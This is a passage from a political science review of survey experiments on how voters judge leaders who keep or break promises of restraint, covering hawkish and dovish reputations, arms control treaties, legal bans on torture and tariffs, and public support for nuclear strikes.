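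By the same calculation, applied to people instead of countries, breaking the promise would lower approval by about 1.3 points among the most dovish respondents and raise it by nearly half a point among the most hawkish. The effect on approval would change from negative to positive at about 4 on the five-point hawkishness scale.

For many people, the promise would not change whether they prefer war or staying out. People who score below about 2.4 on hawkishness would prefer to stay out even without the promise, and those above 4 would prefer to fight despite it. Only people in between would favour the war if the leader had said nothing but oppose it because of the promise. If hawkishness scores roughly follow a bell curve, a little over half of respondents fall in that range. A plain reading of the 2014 figures suggests that people mind a broken promise only half as much as a broken threat.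 If so, the upper limit drops to about 3.3 and the group shrinks to just over a third of respondents.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that threats are neutral. If doves dislike threats, some of their apparent hostility to the war and to the breach was really hostility to the threat. A leader who breaks a promise to stay out has made no threat, so doves would judge her less harshly than the projection implies. If hawks like threats, they would judge her more harshly than it implies. The two camps would then be closer than the projection puts them. Separating these effects would take an experiment that measures hawkishness and includes both a leader who backs in and one who fights without having said anything beforehand.

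Nomikos and Sambanis's theory implies instead that the result of the war matters more than the promise. A leader who backs in and wins quickly has delivered what many voters wanted, but one who loses has both broken a promise and failed. Keeping the promise could also hurt a leader. If the Pentagon thinks an invader can be beaten, but the president lets it take over a neighbouring country to honour a campaign promise, voters may well conclude that the president is not up to the job. Levy and colleagues could not test any of this because their story left out how the war went.

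## When keeping a promise of restraint costs support

The president in the 2014 experiment by Levy and colleagues had no party and no record, and respondents cared little whether that president fought or stayed out. Real presidents have both, and if voters think less of some presidents than of others for staying out of the same conflict, those presidents lose support by keeping a promise of restraint, and may lose more than they would by breaking it. The support a leader gains by acting, *v* in the earlier notation, then depends partly on who the leader is.

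### Why restraint is cheaper for a hawk

Richard Nixon was known as a fervent anti-communist when he opened relations with China in the early 1970s, and the policy was popular at home. This led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) examines the idea formally. Voters know less about a foreign rival than the president does, so they judge a conciliatory policy partly by who adopted it. When a known hawk holds back, they can infer that the circumstances favoured restraint, and he looks prudent. A dove might have held back anyway, so the same decision can look like weakness.

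Trager and Vavreck sketch this inference with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of crisis. In the first, both hawks and doves would fight if they knew the facts; in the second, only hawks would; in the third, neither would. The president knows which kind it is, but voters do not. If a known hawk stays out, the crisis must be of the third kind, so every voter can conclude that the president did what they would have done. If a known dove stays out, the crisis is equally likely to be of the second or third kind, so a hawkish voter sees an even chance that the country should have fought.

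When leaders go to war, the advantage shifts to doves. A dove fights only in crises where everyone would agree with her. Dovish voters have reason to doubt a hawk's decision because he also fights in crises where they would not.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found mixed evidence for the hawk's advantage in a series of survey experiments. For one experiment, which they had already described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Respondents read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027, known as either a hawk or a dove, who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. Half read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises there, and half that he left policy unchanged.

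The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in kind, the hawk gained support, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

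President Richards had made no promise, so these figures measure the popularity of restraint, not of keeping a promise. His restraint also meant giving something up. That is closer to making a pledge of restraint than to keeping one, because a president who keeps a promise not to send troops leaves them where they are. Respondents preferred both presidents to maintain the status quo, which should help a leader who has only promised to do that. But once a rival has invaded its neighbour, voters may see doing nothing as a concession.

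### Approval for staying out as promised

Trager and Vavreck's stories do include a promise of restraint. In October 2008, about 2,500 Americans read that a foreign country had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. They also read that the United States had a significant security interest in the regional balance of power, and that experts expected between 2,000 and 5,000 American casualties in a full-scale war. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, the foreign country invaded, and the president sent no troops. In the others, the president said the American military would protect the smaller country, then won a concession without fighting, backed down, or fought a year-long war that killed more than 4,000 Americans and ended in victory or failure.

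Only 35 per cent approved of the president who promised to stay out and did, compared with 24 per cent for the president who backed down, 40 per cent for the one who fought and lost, and 55 per cent for the one who fought and won. The gap between losing and staying out is small enough to be chance, but Trager and Vavreck had expected losing to be clearly worse. The smaller country was overrun in both cases, and the only material difference was the money and lives spent on the war.

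No version has a president who promises to stay out and then fights. We can roughly estimate such a president's approval by applying the 12-point inconsistency cost from the 2014 experiment. Approval would be 43 per cent after a victory and 28 per cent after a defeat, against 35 per cent for keeping the promise. Breaking the promise would therefore raise expected approval if the chance of victory were better than about 47 per cent. If the inconsistency cost is zero, as the 2021 replication suggests, even a certain defeat would be no worse for approval than keeping the promise. This estimate combines two samples and two stories, and the presidents who fought in the 2008 experiment had threatened to do so, which may have affected their approval.

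A more definite promise of restraint might give a president less reason to break it. In a larger experiment in 2006, with 10,400 respondents, approval fell by 15 points when a president said the United States would "not tolerate" an invasion and then did nothing, but by 24 points when the president had specifically committed the military. If firm wording increased the loss of approval for breaking a promise of restraint in the same proportion, that loss would rise from 12 points to about 19. Approval after a victory would then be 36 per cent, almost the same as for staying out, so the president would gain little approval by breaking the promise.

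These averages hide differences between presidents. Trager and Vavreck randomly varied the president's party and whether the other party in Congress supported or criticised the president. The table shows the percentage who approved.

| President | Stayed out as promised | Fought and lost | Fought and won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 34 | 34 | 58 |
| Democrat | 37 | 47 | 53 |
| Republican, judged by independents | 43 | 26 | 61 |
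| Democrat, judged by independents | 29 | 37 | 56 |
| Republican, supported by Democrats in Congress | 27 | 39 | 64 |
| Republican, criticised by Democrats in Congress | 41 | 30 | 51 |
| Democrat, supported by Republicans in Congress | 43 | 43 | 53 |
| Democrat, criticised by Republicans in Congress | 33 | 51 | 54 |

Across all respondents, the president's party made no detectable difference to approval for staying out. Party loyalty may have hidden a difference, since 56 per cent of Democratic respondents approved of a Democrat who stayed out but only 17 per cent approved of a Republican who did. Independents, who have no such loyalty, reacted as the theory predicts, with 65 per cent disapproving of a Democrat who stayed out and 23 per cent disapproving of a Republican. But only 47 independents read about a president who stayed out, so this 42-point gap has a margin of error of about 26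 points either way.

Averaged across the two war outcomes, independents' approval of a Democratic president was 17 points higher for fighting than for staying out, while their approval of a Republican was 3 points lower. Subtracting 12 points for breaking a promise would leave the Democrat 5 points better off for breaking it and the Republican 15 points worse off. Because there were so few respondents, the difference between the two presidents is more reliable than either figure.

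Defeat also hurt Democrats less. Among all respondents, 34 per cent disapproved of a Democrat who lost the war, compared with 53 per cent for a Republican. However, the survey took place during George W. Bush's unpopular wars, which could have made people harsher on Republicans. Trager and Vavreck checked this after the 2008 election by asking 664 students about a president who was always a Democrat but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. The pattern was much the same, which suggests that it came from the reputation and not just the party label.

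### What the opposition can do for a dove

A dove can gain credibility if hawks publicly agree with her. In the 2006 experiment, a Democrat who stayed out gained 9 points of approval when Republicans in Congress supported her, whereas a Republican gained only 2 points from Democratic support. In 2008, a Democrat whom Republicans criticised whatever she did had 33 per cent approval for staying out and 51 per cent for losing a war. When Republicans supported her, approval was 43 per cent in both cases, so fighting a losing war no longer made her more popular than staying out.

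Each of these 2008 figures comes from only about 45 people, so differences of 10 or even 18 points could be due to chance. Some results are also odd. Approval of a Republican president who stayed out was 14 points lower with Democratic support than with Democratic criticism, perhaps because Republican voters already disliked the decision and Democratic praise confirmed their doubts. The broader pattern did reach statistical significance: Republican support helped a president more when he stayed out, and Democratic support helped more when he went to war.

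Republicans in Congress have little reason to give a dove this support. Trager and Vavreck expect each party to act according to its reputation when in opposition, so Republicans would rarely endorse a Democrat's efforts at peace. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz examine what a dove must offer Republicans to win their support for arms control treaties, which need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. They use a formal model and four historical cases.

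In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival spends *n*. A politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *h* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two sides are competing for. The more hawkish the politician, the larger *h* is. Suppose that both countries spend 25 per cent and sign a treaty to cut to 15 per cent. With three illustrative values of *h*, the results are:

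| Politician | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only we cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president (*h* = 1.5) | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Senator whose vote decides (*h* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Dovish president (*h* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The hawkish president and the senator both want the treaty only if the rival will honour it. The dovish president would want it even if the rival cheated, because she wants to spend less on the military anyway. The senator can therefore infer that the treaty is safe if a hawk signs it, but not if a dove does.

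The dove can solve this by winning over a better-informed and more hawkish senator, usually with extra military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know about the deal, because the hawk would have demanded more for a treaty the rival was likely to break. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a ratification premium.

Nixon gave up very little to win support for SALT I, his first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union. In 1972 the Senate approved both parts of it by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military chiefs a new submarine and a bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had intended to buy these anyway.

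Jimmy Carter had cancelled that bomber, the B-1, and had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons. When he sought approval for the next agreement, SALT II, in 1979, Senator Sam Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defence budget to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms, rather than the 3 per cent Carter had requested. He resisted for months before conceding about 4 per cent on 12 December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

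The contrast between Nixon and Carter is partly due to timing, since Nixon negotiated while relations with the Soviet Union were improving and Carter while they were worsening. Kreps and colleagues therefore add two post-Cold War treaties with similar terms. The Senate approved George W. Bush's treaty unanimously, but approved Barack Obama's New START only after he agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Across all the major treaties since 1945, Republican presidents signed more and won larger majorities, but the rate of ratification did not differ significantly between the parties. Doves can get restraint approved, but spending elsewhere offsets some of it.

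The model covers what a dove may have to give up to enter into a restraint, before voters have any promise to hold her to. This isn't an audience cost, because the model leaves voters out. Kreps and colleagues justify leaving them out with a poll taken just before the New START vote, in which most Americans supported the treaty but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. The model also doesn't cover a promise that the president has already made to the public.

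### When the rival is hostile

The rival also affects how much support a leader loses by showing restraint. For Gottfried and Trager's *A Preference for War* (2016), 2,500 American adults read in the summer of 2012 about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. The Russian leader either called for negotiations or declared that if Russia's rights were not respected at the table, they would be on the battlefield. The dispute then ended either in a peaceful division, which gave the United States anything from none of the territory to all of it, or in a war that killed about 1,500 people on each side and gave one side the whole territory. In every version, the president's opponents criticised him.

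Respondents liked an equal split best. Approval was 29 per cent when the United States got nothing, 80 per cent when it got half, and 66 per cent when it got more. Neither Republicans nor Democrats rewarded a president for taking more than half. A president who shows restraint by stopping at an equal split therefore need not fear that voters wanted more.

As the American share rose from nothing to half, most of the gain in approval came between 30 and 50 per cent. A 30 per cent share brought the president little more approval than getting nothing, so a president offered 30 per cent might prefer to gamble on a war. The Russian leader's threat strengthened this temptation by lowering approval for settlements that gave the United States less than half and raising approval for a victorious war by 18 points. Gottfried and Trager suggest that people see a concession made under threat as imposed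 on them, and so as unfair.

The experiment varied the Russian leader's words, not any promise by the president, so it again measures how popular restraint is. But its 18-point effect is larger than the 12-point penalty that Levy and colleagues found for breaking a promise to stay out. If the two effects can be added, a threatening speech by the rival could be enough to cancel the penalty for a president who broke the promise and won. A president is also most likely to face such a speech in the kind of crisis that tests the promise.

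### Who can keep a promise cheaply

On this evidence, presidents with a hawkish reputation lose the least support for restraint, especially when the rival is civil and the result leaves both countries about equal. A dovish president needs hawks to vouch for her and may have to offer them something in return. But only Trager and Vavreck's stories contain an explicit promise of restraint, and the president in them always keeps it, so the results cannot show how much of the approval is for keeping the promise and how much is for the policy.

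A promise could also weaken the hawk's advantage. In the example with three kinds of crisis, voters trusted the hawk because he would have fought in the second kind. Suppose he has promised to stay out, and breaking the promise would do him enough political damage that he would stay out of the second kind too. Then his staying out no longer shows that the crisis was of the third kind, and a hawkish voter has as much reason to doubt him as to doubt a dove. If the promise is strong enough to restrain any president in any crisis, voters learn nothing about the crisis from seeing it kept.

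A hawkish leader would then benefit from his reputation mainly when he made the promise, because voters could infer that someone with his views must have had good reason to make it. After that, his reputation would help him only to the extent that voters thought he was still free to fight. An experiment could test this by describing hawkish and dovish presidents who make the same promise and face the same invasion, with half of each group breaking the promise.

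A foreign government has further reason to be cautious about a hawk's promise. Leaders weigh more than approval, and a hawk probably places a higher value on whatever else he could gain by acting (*g* in the earlier notation). He may therefore be more inclined than a dove to break the promise, even if keeping it would lose him less support. The foreign government may also suspect that a conciliatory promise from a leader with a hawkish record is a trick.

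## What a treaty or legal ban adds

The presidents in these experiments only said that the country would stay out of a war. States also write promises of restraint into treaties, constitutions and statutes, hoping that legal commitments will bind a government more tightly than a speech would. They hope this partly because voters who would overlook a broken promise might still object to a broken law.

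Experiments on law and public opinion have measured three things: support for an act the law forbids, such as torturing prisoners or raising tariffs; approval of a leader who has done it; and willingness to punish, for example by backing sanctions or voting the leader out. A change in one need not change the others. A citizen who turns against torture when she learns that it is illegal may still approve of a president who orders it, because she likes his economic policy. Her change of mind adds to his audience cost only if it also lowers her opinion of him.

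In the earlier notation, a legal ban could lower *v*, the support a leader gains by acting, if it persuades people that the act is wrong. It could also raise *a*, the inconsistency cost, by making the breach look worse. Most experiments on law have measured something close to the effect on *v*.

### Torture and the type of agreement

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, built an experiment into two national surveys in the United States. He chose torture as a relatively tough test because people often put national security first when judging it. Respondents read about torture as a way of getting information from captured combatants. Some also read that torture violates principles of international law that the United States has committed to in several treaties. Wallace then asked how much they supported its use, not whether they approved of a leader who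 had ordered it.

In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, which had 2,792 respondents, support was 0.20 points lower among people who had read about the law, with a margin of error from about 0.06 to 0.34. That difference is equivalent to one person in five answering one step lower on the scale and everyone else answering the same.

Wallace also varied the situation, including whether the prisoners belonged to a regular army and whether the enemy tortured Americans. Information about the law had the largest effect where the pressure to use torture was greatest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people respected the law only when it was convenient. One possible reason is that most people already oppose torture where it seems to have little point, so information about the law can change few minds. The result is encouraging for restraint pledges, which only matter when a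 government is tempted to break them.

Agreements differ in how binding they are (obligation), how exactly they define what they forbid (precision), and how much enforcement they leave to a third party such as a court (delegation). Wallace found that obligation made little difference to support for torture, while precision and delegation mattered much more.

A binding rule can still be vague enough for a government to deny breaking it. The UN Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, defines torture as the deliberate infliction of severe pain or suffering. In August 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department argued that physical pain counted only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Anyone who accepted that reading could oppose torture and still support the interrogations the government was conducting. A more exact rule would have made the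 argument harder to defend, and a court with authority over the question would have given the public a ruling from outside the government.

Wallace's result on obligation is the closest this research comes to testing whether a legal commitment is worth more than a political one. It suggests that a government seeking public support for a restraint should worry less about whether the text is formally binding than about its definitions and who will judge a breach. However, people might support torture equally under a binding and a non-binding agreement and still think worse of a president who violated the binding one. Wallace's question could not have detected such an effect on *a*, because it was about the act and not the president.

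Political ideology also strongly affected how people responded, but the direction of the effect depended on the agreement's design, so neither side of politics was consistently more responsive to international law. A feature that makes a treaty more persuasive to some voters may do less for others, which matters to a government whose supporters are mostly on one side.

### A null result and seven more surveys

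*International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture* (Chilton and Versteeg 2016) found, in a survey experiment with Americans, that neither the argument that torture violated international law nor the argument that it violated constitutional law reduced support for it by a statistically significant amount. A bare majority of those who read no legal argument supported torture. If law works through the public, a constitutional ban might have been expected to do more than a treaty, because it is the country's own law and domestic judges can enforce it.

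Chilton and Versteeg's result contradicts Wallace less than it seems to. In recent American data, answers about torture vary so much that an experiment would need about 775 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points. With smaller groups, a null result is quite likely even when the effect is real. But the result does count against any large effect, and it doesn't support the idea that voters treat their own constitution as more of a barrier than a treaty.

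The seven-country replication by Bassan-Nygate and colleagues included a simplified version of Wallace's experiment. The prisoners were always irregular fighters, and the story left out whether the enemy used torture. The table shows the results from the study's supplement. Support for torture and the sense of obligation to international law are averages on scales from 1 to 5, and the support figures combine people who read about the law with people who did not.

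| Sample | Support for torture | Effect of reading about the law | Sense of legal obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.1 | −0.25 | 4.10 |
| Germany | 2.0 | −0.08 | 4.19 |
| India | 3.6 | −0.09 | 3.95 |
| Israel | 3.2 | −0.14 | 3.68 |
| Japan | 2.0 | −0.11 | 3.92 |
| Nigeria | 3.3 | −0.44 | 3.94 |
| United States | 2.7 | −0.23 | 3.85 |
| All seven | 2.7 | −0.19 | 3.95 |

Support fell in every country, and the average effect was almost the same as Wallace's. The American estimate of 0.23 points makes it more likely that Wallace was right and that Chilton and Versteeg missed a small effect. The evidence is weakest in Germany, where chance could plausibly explain the result (*p* = 0.08), and India is borderline (*p* = 0.05). The replication's one clear failure was also in India, in a separate experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy.

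It is hard to say why the effect is more than five times as large in Nigeria as in Germany. Sampling error accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between countries. Differences in initial support for torture do not seem to explain the rest. Germans hardly supported torture to begin with, but Brazilians supported it almost as little and their support fell three times as much. Support barely fell among Indians, who had supported torture the most.

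People's sense of obligation to international law doesn't explain the pattern either. When Bassan-Nygate and colleagues pooled the samples, people with a stronger sense of obligation did react more to the information. Yet Germans felt the most obligation on average and reacted the least. Perhaps many of them already assumed that torture was illegal, so the information wasn't new to them.

In all of these experiments, the people who read nothing about the law still lived in countries that had banned torture, and many of them must have known it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reminding people about the ban. The ban may have had a larger effect by shaping what people think of torture, and a survey that only adds a sentence to a story can't detect that. On the other hand, respondents read a plain statement that torture was illegal, with no government lawyer disputing it.

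The effect of reading about the law is small compared with existing differences in opinion. Average support was about 1.6 points higher in India than in Japan, more than eight times the law's average effect of 0.19 points. A treaty that shifted opinion by that much would not stop a government whose voters strongly favoured the forbidden act.

It could still matter where voters were evenly divided. On a scale that spans four points, 0.19 is about 5 per cent of the range. Suppose a treaty against entering a foreign war lowered support for going in by 5 percentage points, and people adjusted their opinion of the president to match. In the 2014 experiment by Levy and colleagues, *v* would fall from 2 to −3, and the president's reward for keeping the promise would rise from 10 points to 15. If the inconsistency cost is zero, as the 2021 replication suggests, the treaty would turn a 2-point loss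 for keeping the promise into a 3-point gain. This is only an illustration, since opinions about torture and war may not respond to law in the same way, and few people adjust their view of a president so exactly.

### When people already have a view of the policy

Trade agreements are largely promises not to raise barriers against another country's goods, so a government that breaks one has broken a legal pledge of restraint. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) used a randomised survey experiment on trade policy to separate people's reaction to the broken agreement from their reaction to the policy itself. He asked how people responded to a leader who had broken the agreement, which comes much closer to measuring an audience cost than Wallace's question did.

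People who supported or opposed free trade reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement. The broken agreement affected only those with no opinion on trade policy. Chaudoin concluded that voters' own preferences limit how much audience costs can influence policymakers.

People with firm views may still care as much about broken agreements as everyone else. Suppose that everyone gives a new tariff a private score, subtracts 12 if it breaks an agreement, and approves of the leader if the result is above zero. A keen protectionist who starts at 40 ends at 28 and still approves. A free trader who starts at −40 ends at −52 and still disapproves. Someone who starts at 5 ends at −7 and switches to disapproving, although the breach lowered all three scores equally. Whether people with firm views care less or just as much makes no difference to the leader, because most of them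 will judge her as they would have without the agreement.

The size of the penalty then depends on how many people are undecided. If 30 per cent of voters have no opinion on trade and the breach lowers approval by 20 points among them, the leader loses 6 points overall. If a campaign over tariffs persuades half of them to take a side, she loses 3. Industries and opposition parties are most likely to run such a campaign when she is considering a breach, so an agreement may influence fewer voters just as it starts to matter. A leader can also get voters to take sides by arguing for the policy before breaking the agreement. She doesn't need to persuade them all, since those who decide against the policy would oppose her over the policy itself, not the agreement.

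Chaudoin's finding seems to conflict with Wallace's, since many people have firm views on torture and information about the law still influenced them. The two results can both hold if the law affects opinion differently in each case. Learning that treaties forbid torture may give someone a reason to think it is wrong, but learning that a treaty forbids a tariff tells her little about whether the tariff would protect jobs or raise prices. When people judge an act in moral terms, a ban may therefore lower support by changing that judgment. When they judge it by its material results, the ban has to rely on their dislike of broken agreements.

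Tomz found that politically active citizens imposed an especially large penalty for empty threats, whereas on trade they should react least, because they presumably already have opinions. But Tomz invented his crisis, so even the most active respondents had no settled view of it. Experiments with invented crises may therefore exaggerate the penalty a leader would face after months of public argument about a real one.

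### Paris and criticism from abroad

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government promises to limit its country's greenhouse gas emissions to a target it sets itself. No court can penalise a government for missing its target, and the agreement relies on social pressure instead. On Wallace's dimensions, it is weak in obligation and delegation, but a numerical target can be fairly precise and gives voters a clear standard for judging their government.

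Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested the effect of foreign criticism in survey experiments with national samples of Americans. The criticism shifted opinion in favour of compliance, which gave politicians more reason to honour the agreement. It was more effective against countries that had partly complied. Tingley and Tomz measured support for keeping the promise, whereas Wallace measured support for the forbidden act.

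Other American survey experiments found that public support for emissions controls was much higher when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement than when it had not, both overall and within each political party. A voluntary commitment was enough to shift opinion, which fits Wallace's finding that formal obligation makes little difference.

Foreign pressure doesn't always have this effect. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment about an Arctic dispute, a Russian leader's threat made Americans less willing to accept a settlement and more willing to fight. The critics in the Paris experiments could point to a standard that the United States had accepted, whereas the Russian leader was demanding territory. If that explains the difference, an agreement helps other countries complain without seeming to bully, which makes their complaints more useful to people at home who want the promise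 kept.

It is risky to apply these results to war, because a promise to limit emissions differs from a promise not to fight in two ways. A government can stay out of a war by doing nothing, but it usually has to adopt expensive policies to reduce emissions. A country can also partly keep an emissions promise, for example by making four-fifths of the cuts, and foreign critics can then press it for the rest. A government that promised to send no troops and then sent them has not obviously kept any part of its promise, though it might claim to have done so if it sent only advisers.

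### Approving of lawful fighters and helping them

Another experiment measured both approval and willingness to act, but it concerned foreign fighters, not the respondents' own leader. In 2019, researchers surveyed 2,009 people in the United States, 2,198 in Britain and 2,051 in France about a civil war between a foreign government and an armed opposition group. Everyone first read that the laws of war restrict attacks on civilians, the abuse of prisoners and the use of land mines. They then read that each side had been either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight.

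Average approval of how a side was fighting, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.35 to 0.40 if the side violated the law and 0.55 to 0.60 if it obeyed. The gap was smallest for the government's forces among French respondents (0.09) and largest for the opposition group among British respondents (0.22). The effect did not depend on whether the government was a democracy or whether the rebels wanted to secede or take over the country.

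A gap of 0.20 on this scale equals 0.8 points on a five-point scale, about four times the effect of law on support for torture. But the two effects aren't directly comparable. Wallace's respondents all judged torture, and only the information about the law varied. In the civil war experiment, a side that violated the law had presumably also attacked civilians or abused prisoners. People who knew nothing of the Geneva Conventions would object to such conduct, so the 0.20 combines the effect of the law with the effect of the conduct it forbids. The civil war experiment also had no group that read nothing about a side's conduct, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is a reward for obeying and how much is a penalty for violating.

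Respondents were much more hesitant to support action. The researchers asked what economic policy their own government should adopt toward each side, on a scale from 1 (sanctions) through 4 (nothing) to 7 (foreign aid). British respondents, who were the least generous, averaged 5.0 for a foreign government that obeyed the law and 4.2 for one that violated it. Even violators were slightly on the aid side, although an average can conceal people who wanted sanctions. Support for a speech about the two sides followed a similar pattern. Across the three countries, the average for violators was between 3.5 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant saying nothing, so people leaned only slightly toward condemning them.

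Few respondents wanted to send troops to help either side. Among Americans, 16 per cent supported intervening for an opposition group that obeyed the law, compared with 8.5 per cent for one that violated it. The foreign government's compliance had no significant effect on Americans' support for intervening on its side. In Britain, obeying the law raised support for intervening on the government's side from 12 to 16 per cent and on the opposition's side from 5 to 7 per cent. In France, it raised support for intervening on the government's side from 14 to 17 per cent and had no significant effect for the opposition.

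The researchers repeated the survey with 549 Americans in March 2024, varying how much the war affected American interests and how costly involvement would be. The law made more difference when more was at stake for the United States. When American interests were low, approval of the foreign government was 0.53 if it obeyed the law and 0.43 if it did not. When they were high, the figures were 0.55 and 0.35. Most of the change came from lower approval of violators, which is consistent with Wallace's finding that law matters more under pressure.

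However, these were other people's crimes, and the American interests at stake did not depend on them, so a respondent could condemn the fighters without giving up anything she wanted. A voter whose own president has broken a treaty may also have to weigh the breach against a military advantage for her country and her loyalty to his party.

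## Nuclear weapons and the pull of military advantage

Experiments on nuclear weapons describe wars in which restraint means forgoing a nuclear strike that would work better than the alternatives or would save the lives of the country's own soldiers. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some scholars attribute this to a "nuclear taboo", a prohibition so strong that people hardly think of breaking it. The experiments began as a test of that claim.

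Most of the stories contain no promise, so they cannot measure *a*, the support a leader loses for being inconsistent. They measure something close to *v*, the support a leader gains by acting, in this case by ordering a nuclear strike, which governments have avoided for decades. If *v* is high even for such a strike, a leader who had pledged never to order one might lose little support by breaking the pledge.

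### When the nuclear weapon works better

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. American forces could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either attack would kill about a thousand Syrian civilians. The nuclear attack had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version of the scenario, while the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance.

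When the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional attack had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to about half when it had a 45 per cent chance. Many people, then, avoided the nuclear weapon only when it offered no military advantage.

Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge them largely by their military usefulness. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies. That fear gives voters a reason to want their government to keep a pledge while rivals are also holding back, but much less reason once a rival has used the weapon and set the precedent.

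The type of weapon mattered more in a later experiment. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to assess military strikes that differed in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when these were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also affected their answers when expected deaths and the chance of success were the same.

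That is hard to reconcile with a public that looks only at results. But a large enough military advantage can outweigh a real aversion, as it did in the Syrian story. What people think they would lose by holding back also matters, and in the harshest version of that choice they must decide between protecting foreign civilians and protecting American soldiers.

### An Iranian city against 20,000 soldiers

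*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presents a fictional dilemma like the one President Harry Truman faced in 1945, when he could expect heavy losses from an invasion of Japan. Iran breaks its nuclear agreement and attacks an American warship, and the United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can continue towards Tehran, which will kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by destroying one of its cities.

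They put the choice to a representative sample of Americans in 2015. Some read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, some about one that would kill 2 million, and some about conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. About 56 per cent preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war, and a majority also preferred the conventional bombing. Almost half preferred the larger nuclear strike, which would kill a hundred Iranians for every American soldier saved, as Sagan pointed out in Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

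In a further version, the alternative to the strike was a peace that left Ayatollah Khamenei as Iran's spiritual leader. More than 40 per cent of respondents still chose to kill 100,000 civilians. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* attributes this to a desire for vengeance, because the war could have ended without the strike. That is plausible, since Iran had struck first in the story, and it means that *v* here partly measures anger at the enemy. A provocation that tests a promise of restraint is likely to cause such anger too.

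Americans are not obviously unusual. For *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and again found that public preferences depended on what the weapon would achieve. All four countries are democracies that have nuclear weapons, or in Israel's case almost certainly have them, so the result may not extend to publics in countries without them.

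### Preferring a strike and approving of one

Sagan and Valentino asked people separately whether they wanted a nuclear strike and whether they would approve of a president who had ordered one. Just over 59 per cent said they would support the president's decision, whether the strike killed 100,000 people or 2 million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

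In the 2-million version, the share who approved of the strike was about 11 points higher than the share who preferred it. Even if everyone who preferred the strike also approved of it, more than a fifth of those who did not prefer it must have approved of it too. Raising the number of deaths twentyfold lowered the share who preferred the strike by about 8 points but did not change approval.

Polls taken before a crisis may overstate how harshly the public would judge a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. Most people may oppose an act beforehand but judge it more mildly once it is done. They may rally to a president in wartime out of loyalty, or find it easier to accept a terrible decision someone else has made than to make it themselves.

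Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found a similar gap in two survey experiments. Respondents were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the president made the decision than if they made it themselves, according to World BEYOND War's summary, *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*. The summary suggests that the public was rallying behind the president. Republicans were especially likely to support the president's decision and to blame civilians in the country attacked, according to the War Prevention Initiative.

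Results reported in Lawfare suggest that loyalty does not fully explain public support for nuclear use. In survey experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) varied which country used the nuclear weapon and kept the rest of the scenario the same. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible for it.

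Support did not fall when the decision belonged to a foreign leader, though it should have if people approved mainly out of loyalty to their own leader. Schwartz's result fits better with the other explanation, that people find it easier to approve of a strike when they don't have to choose it, although his experiments did not test this directly.

The result also contradicts an assumption in NSC-68, an influential American policy document of 1950. The document predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a much larger share of people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. A government that expects outrage abroad has one more reason to keep a promise of restraint, and Schwartz's figures suggest that friendly publics might not be outraged. However, none of the targets in his stories had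 nuclear weapons, so his respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

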